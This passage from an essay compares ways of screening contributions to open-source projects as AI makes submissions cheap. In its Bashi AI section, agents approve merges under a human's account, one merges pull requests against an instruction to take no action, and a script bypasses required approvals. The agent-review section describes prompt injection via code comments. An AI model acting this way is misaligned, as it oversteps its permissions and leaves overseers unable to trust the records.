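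Conferences have similar rules. CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, lets an author submit up to 25 papers in 2027, but all except one must have at least one author who has had a paper accepted at a recognised venue. A newcomer can get around this by finding an established co-author, which is a kind of vouching. Finding one is much easier at a well-connected university.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research finding that casual contributors make up nearly half of all contributors to popular GitHub projects but make under 2% of the changes. A project could turn them away with little effect for a year, but it would later lose potential maintainers, because maintainers start as newcomers. The paper also cites an estimate, based partly on 294 projects, that one-time contributors' merge rate is 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Stricter maintainers or worse submissions could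 explain the difference. Lamb admits that newcomers face a chicken-and-egg problem but trusts motivated ones to find a way in.

AI can do much of the work that goes into a contributor's record. An account that sends 500 pull requests will probably get some merged, and small corrections are the easiest to automate. A long record still takes years to build, even with AI, and the wait deters casual attackers. But Jia Tan waited more than two years before putting the backdoor into XZ Utils, and a thief can take over an account that somebody else spent years building.

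### Limits on volume

In June, GitHub (2026) introduced the setting that DataFusion uses, which caps how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a project. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. GitHub's reasoning in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* resembles Spence's. Pull requests now take so little time to open that maintainers can't tell from the queue which ones somebody has worked on. Under a cap, contributors have to choose which of their changes they most want reviewed.

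Under a cap of three pull requests, someone with one considered fix loses nothing, but the account that opened 12 in a morning would have had to hold nine back. AI can't make more places in the queue, so the cap would still have this effect with better models. It only restricts people who send a lot, though, so a careless person with a single bad change loses nothing either. Saucer's three AI-written answers to one problem would all have got through if three people had sent one each.

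A cap per person doesn't limit the total either. With a cap of three, 300 outsiders can keep 900 pull requests open. The rise in first-time contributors since June may be one reason DataFusion's queue kept growing. Someone could also get around the cap by running several accounts. GitHub acknowledges that its cap doesn't stop people from spreading their requests over hundreds of projects, and says it is looking for ways to catch them.

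Reports from other projects are mixed. GitHub's announcement quotes a maintainer of AutoGPT, a toolkit for building agents, who says the cap has made the team want to review pull requests again, though companies seldom include complaints when they announce a feature. SciPy, a library for scientific computing, set a looser cap of seven. In *SciPy limit the number of open PRs*, Evgeni reports no harm and no significant benefit from it, and guesses that SciPy's problem was never severe. Evgeni also writes that a limit of one in an unfamiliar project can make well-meaning people feel unwelcome.

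STOC allows five papers per author. Its two previous meetings drew about 800 submissions each. For 2027, the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules, and received 1,665. Other conferences also grew quickly, with ICLR going from 20,000 to 60,000, so STOC's rules may have held the number down. STOC introduced the limit and the video requirement together, so their effects can't be separated.

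An attacker needs only one accepted change. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* similarly argues that restricting outsiders addresses the volume of contributions but not the problem of trust, which requires more reviewers and tighter control over who can do what.

### An owner who answers for the change

A promise to repair a change later works something like a warranty. Suppose a careful author's changes go wrong one time in 20, a careless author's go wrong one time in two, and each repair takes ten hours. To keep the promise, the careful author would spend an average of half an hour per change on repairs, and the careless author five hours. If an agent cuts each repair to six minutes, those averages fall to 18 seconds and three minutes, and hardly anyone would be discouraged from making the promise. These figures are invented, and they assume that authors keep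 the promise, which an unpaid stranger can break by disappearing.

Reviewers still value ownership. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 41.8% of respondents said that before reviewing an AI-written change they look for evidence that a known person will maintain it, and 32.2% said they look for an explicit statement of ownership. Rahman and colleagues also found that reviewers value such statements. However, the two papers share authors and each reports on 239 practitioners from 31 countries, so they almost certainly describe the same survey and aren't independent evidence.

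The survey's written answers show why ownership matters so much. One respondent objected to being treated as "a human debugger to clean up after their bot." Of the 128 usable answers about unequal effort, 57% described reviewing as an exchange, in which reviewers explain and teach more when they can see that the author has put in work. Many respondents accepted AI-written code if a person had checked it, could explain it and would maintain it. In the usable answers about rules for reviewers' own teams, 17.5% proposed limits on the review queue, while a third proposed requiring evidence suited to the change, such as a plan for undoing a database update.

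AI can write a statement of ownership, so the statement carries risk only when the name leads to a real person who has something to lose. An employee who approves a bad change, for example, can lose their job. STOC has stopped hiding authors' names from reviewers, partly because it thinks authors should be willing to stand behind their work. A real name is the riskiest thing a reviewer can ask a hostile sender to provide, whereas an invented name like "Jia Tan" carries no such risk.

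Even inside a company, a person's name on the record may not mean that they decided anything. Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how a company protects its customers' data. To show that two people endorsed each change, it required approval from somebody other than the author. Manji examined 263 merges made into the main version of the code from 3 to 16 October 2026. All of them had such an approval, but in 71 (27%), the only valid approval came from an AI agent acting through Manji's own GitHub account.

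GitHub recorded each of the 71 approvals as an ordinary approval by Manji. Some passed on decisions Manji had made, while in others Manji had left the decision to the agents. Nobody recorded which were which. A human may have decided in any given case, but an auditor reading the record would see two people in every case when there might have been one or none. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried marks of an agent's work.

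The agents' access to Manji's account caused other trouble. One agent merged two pull requests after Manji had told it to do research and take no action. In late September, before the team enforced the rule consistently, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change and restored the setting ten seconds later. GitHub also has no way to record a conditional approval. An engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone first fix a misleading figure, and both were merged without the fix.

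Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from named people, and keeping the protection settings out of agents' reach. Bashi AI hadn't yet made these changes when the study ended. The study covers one company with three engineers, and Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with AI help. But any team whose agents borrow people's accounts could have the same gap, and its records would look normal.

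### The case for leaving review to agents

All five replacements assume that people will keep reviewing. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that they should stop reviewing most changes. Review is supposed to find defects, enforce conventions and keep a team informed about its code, and Monperrus thinks agents can now do all of this faster and at lower cost. Agents can read the whole project and its history, while a person often sees only the changed lines. They can also test a repair instead of just suggesting one.

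Monperrus is especially critical of the arrangement most teams have drifted into, in which agents write the code and people must approve it. Reviewers see that the code looks right and the tests pass, and they approve it because real scrutiny takes more effort than they can give. As agents write more code, the review queue grows and reviews become even less thorough. Monperrus would have a separate agent check each change and call on a person when it is unsure or the stakes are high. People would still decide on lasting design choices, security-critical code in regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen.

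The description of rubber-stamping fits much of the evidence on surface plausibility, and Bashi AI's records suggest that some teams have already moved partway toward it. The claim that agents are ready has weaker support, because Monperrus ran no new experiment and relies partly on agents' rising scores on SWE-bench. SWE-bench scores fixes by running tests, and maintainers who read a sample of fixes that had passed would have rejected about half of them. The newest agents in that sample date from 2025, so today's may well do better.

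Lamb objects that agents still write correct code that solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. DataFusion received a series of patches from different authors, each adding a special case that made one kind of query work but caused others to return wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting them and began work on a general design. Lamb knows of no valuable production system that agents have built, reviewed and maintained without substantial human review, but concedes that people's pull requests often have the same faults. An agent with the whole project in view might also have spotted the pattern.

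A reviewing agent may also miss what the writing agent missed. Monperrus suggests using several different agents and requiring them to agree. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same flaws. Suppose each agent overlooks 10% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, two agents together overlook 1%. If half of the flaws each one overlooks are invisible to every agent, two together overlook about 5.3%, and adding more agents can't bring that below 5%. A person who notices different things could, which is an argument for having both people and agents review the work. The earlier experiment with critique models also favoured combining people with a model.

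Hostile authors are a bigger problem. They can put instructions in a code comment telling the reviewing agent to ignore a flaw, and Monperrus accepts that nobody has a complete defence against this. They can also privately run the same commercial agents on a change and revise it until all of them approve. Monperrus doesn't list deciding whether to trust the author among the purposes of review, so the argument could be right about ordinary defects without answering that question.

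ezyang takes a position in between. Where people need to understand the code, they should go on reviewing it. If a good change needs only mechanical repairs, the maintainer should take it over and have an agent finish it. Otherwise, the maintainer can hand the work back to the contributor or close the request. Where nobody needs to, a project should invest in better automatic checks.

### Projects that refuse outside code

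Some projects have stopped taking pull requests from strangers. By February, GitHub (2026) had added settings that let a project accept pull requests only from approved collaborators or turn them off entirely. MacManus reports that tldraw, a drawing tool, and Flue, a toolkit for building agents, both refuse outside pull requests. Flue automatically closes each one and turns it into a bug report or a discussion. Its maintainers then have their own agents write any code they want.

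This makes the polish of a stranger's code irrelevant. The project wants the stranger's knowledge of a problem, which de Icaza also considers the most dependable part of a pull request to SwiftTerm. But reports can be worthless too. In 2026, the project behind the data-transfer tool curl stopped paying for reports of security flaws, at a time when open-source projects were receiving large numbers of low-quality submissions.

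The web company Vercel still accepts outside contributions to its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, but relies increasingly on its own agents. By late June the project had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests. Vercel then set up separate agents to reproduce bugs, fix them and review the fixes. Four weeks later, by its own count, the agents were writing 25% to 35% of the pull requests it merged and closing 70% to 80% of issues. Lars Grammel, a Vercel engineer, said the team comes to trust a particular agent with particular instructions after seeing it succeed at one kind of bug. A stranger's agent doesn't have that track record with the team.

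A project that accepts no code from outsiders prevents the simplest attack, a malicious pull request from a stranger. But its agents still read bug reports from strangers, which could contain hidden instructions. The project also loses its usual way of finding new maintainers. Godot's foundation was unwilling to accept that loss, so it restricted newcomers instead of excluding them. Its reviewers find the work rewarding largely because a newcomer they teach might later join them.

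### The five kinds of evidence compared

The answers in the table assume current AI systems and a reviewer who actually uses the evidence.

| Evidence | Costs careless senders more? | Costs hostile senders more? | Can AI make it cheap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the author did not write | Yes, because careless work fails more often | Only if the check covers what they hid | Yes, but mainly by making the work correct |
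| Explanation by a person | Yes in live questioning, less on video, hardly at all in writing | Slightly, if they must show themselves | Already in writing, partly on video |
| Track record and vouching | Partly, but careful newcomers pay too | Yes for casual attackers, little for patient ones | It can supply the work but not the years |
| Limits on volume | Only if they send a lot | No, since one change is enough | No, unless people can run many accounts |
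| A named owner | Yes, if the owner really has to make repairs | Yes, if the name leads to a real person | A statement, yes; being answerable, no |
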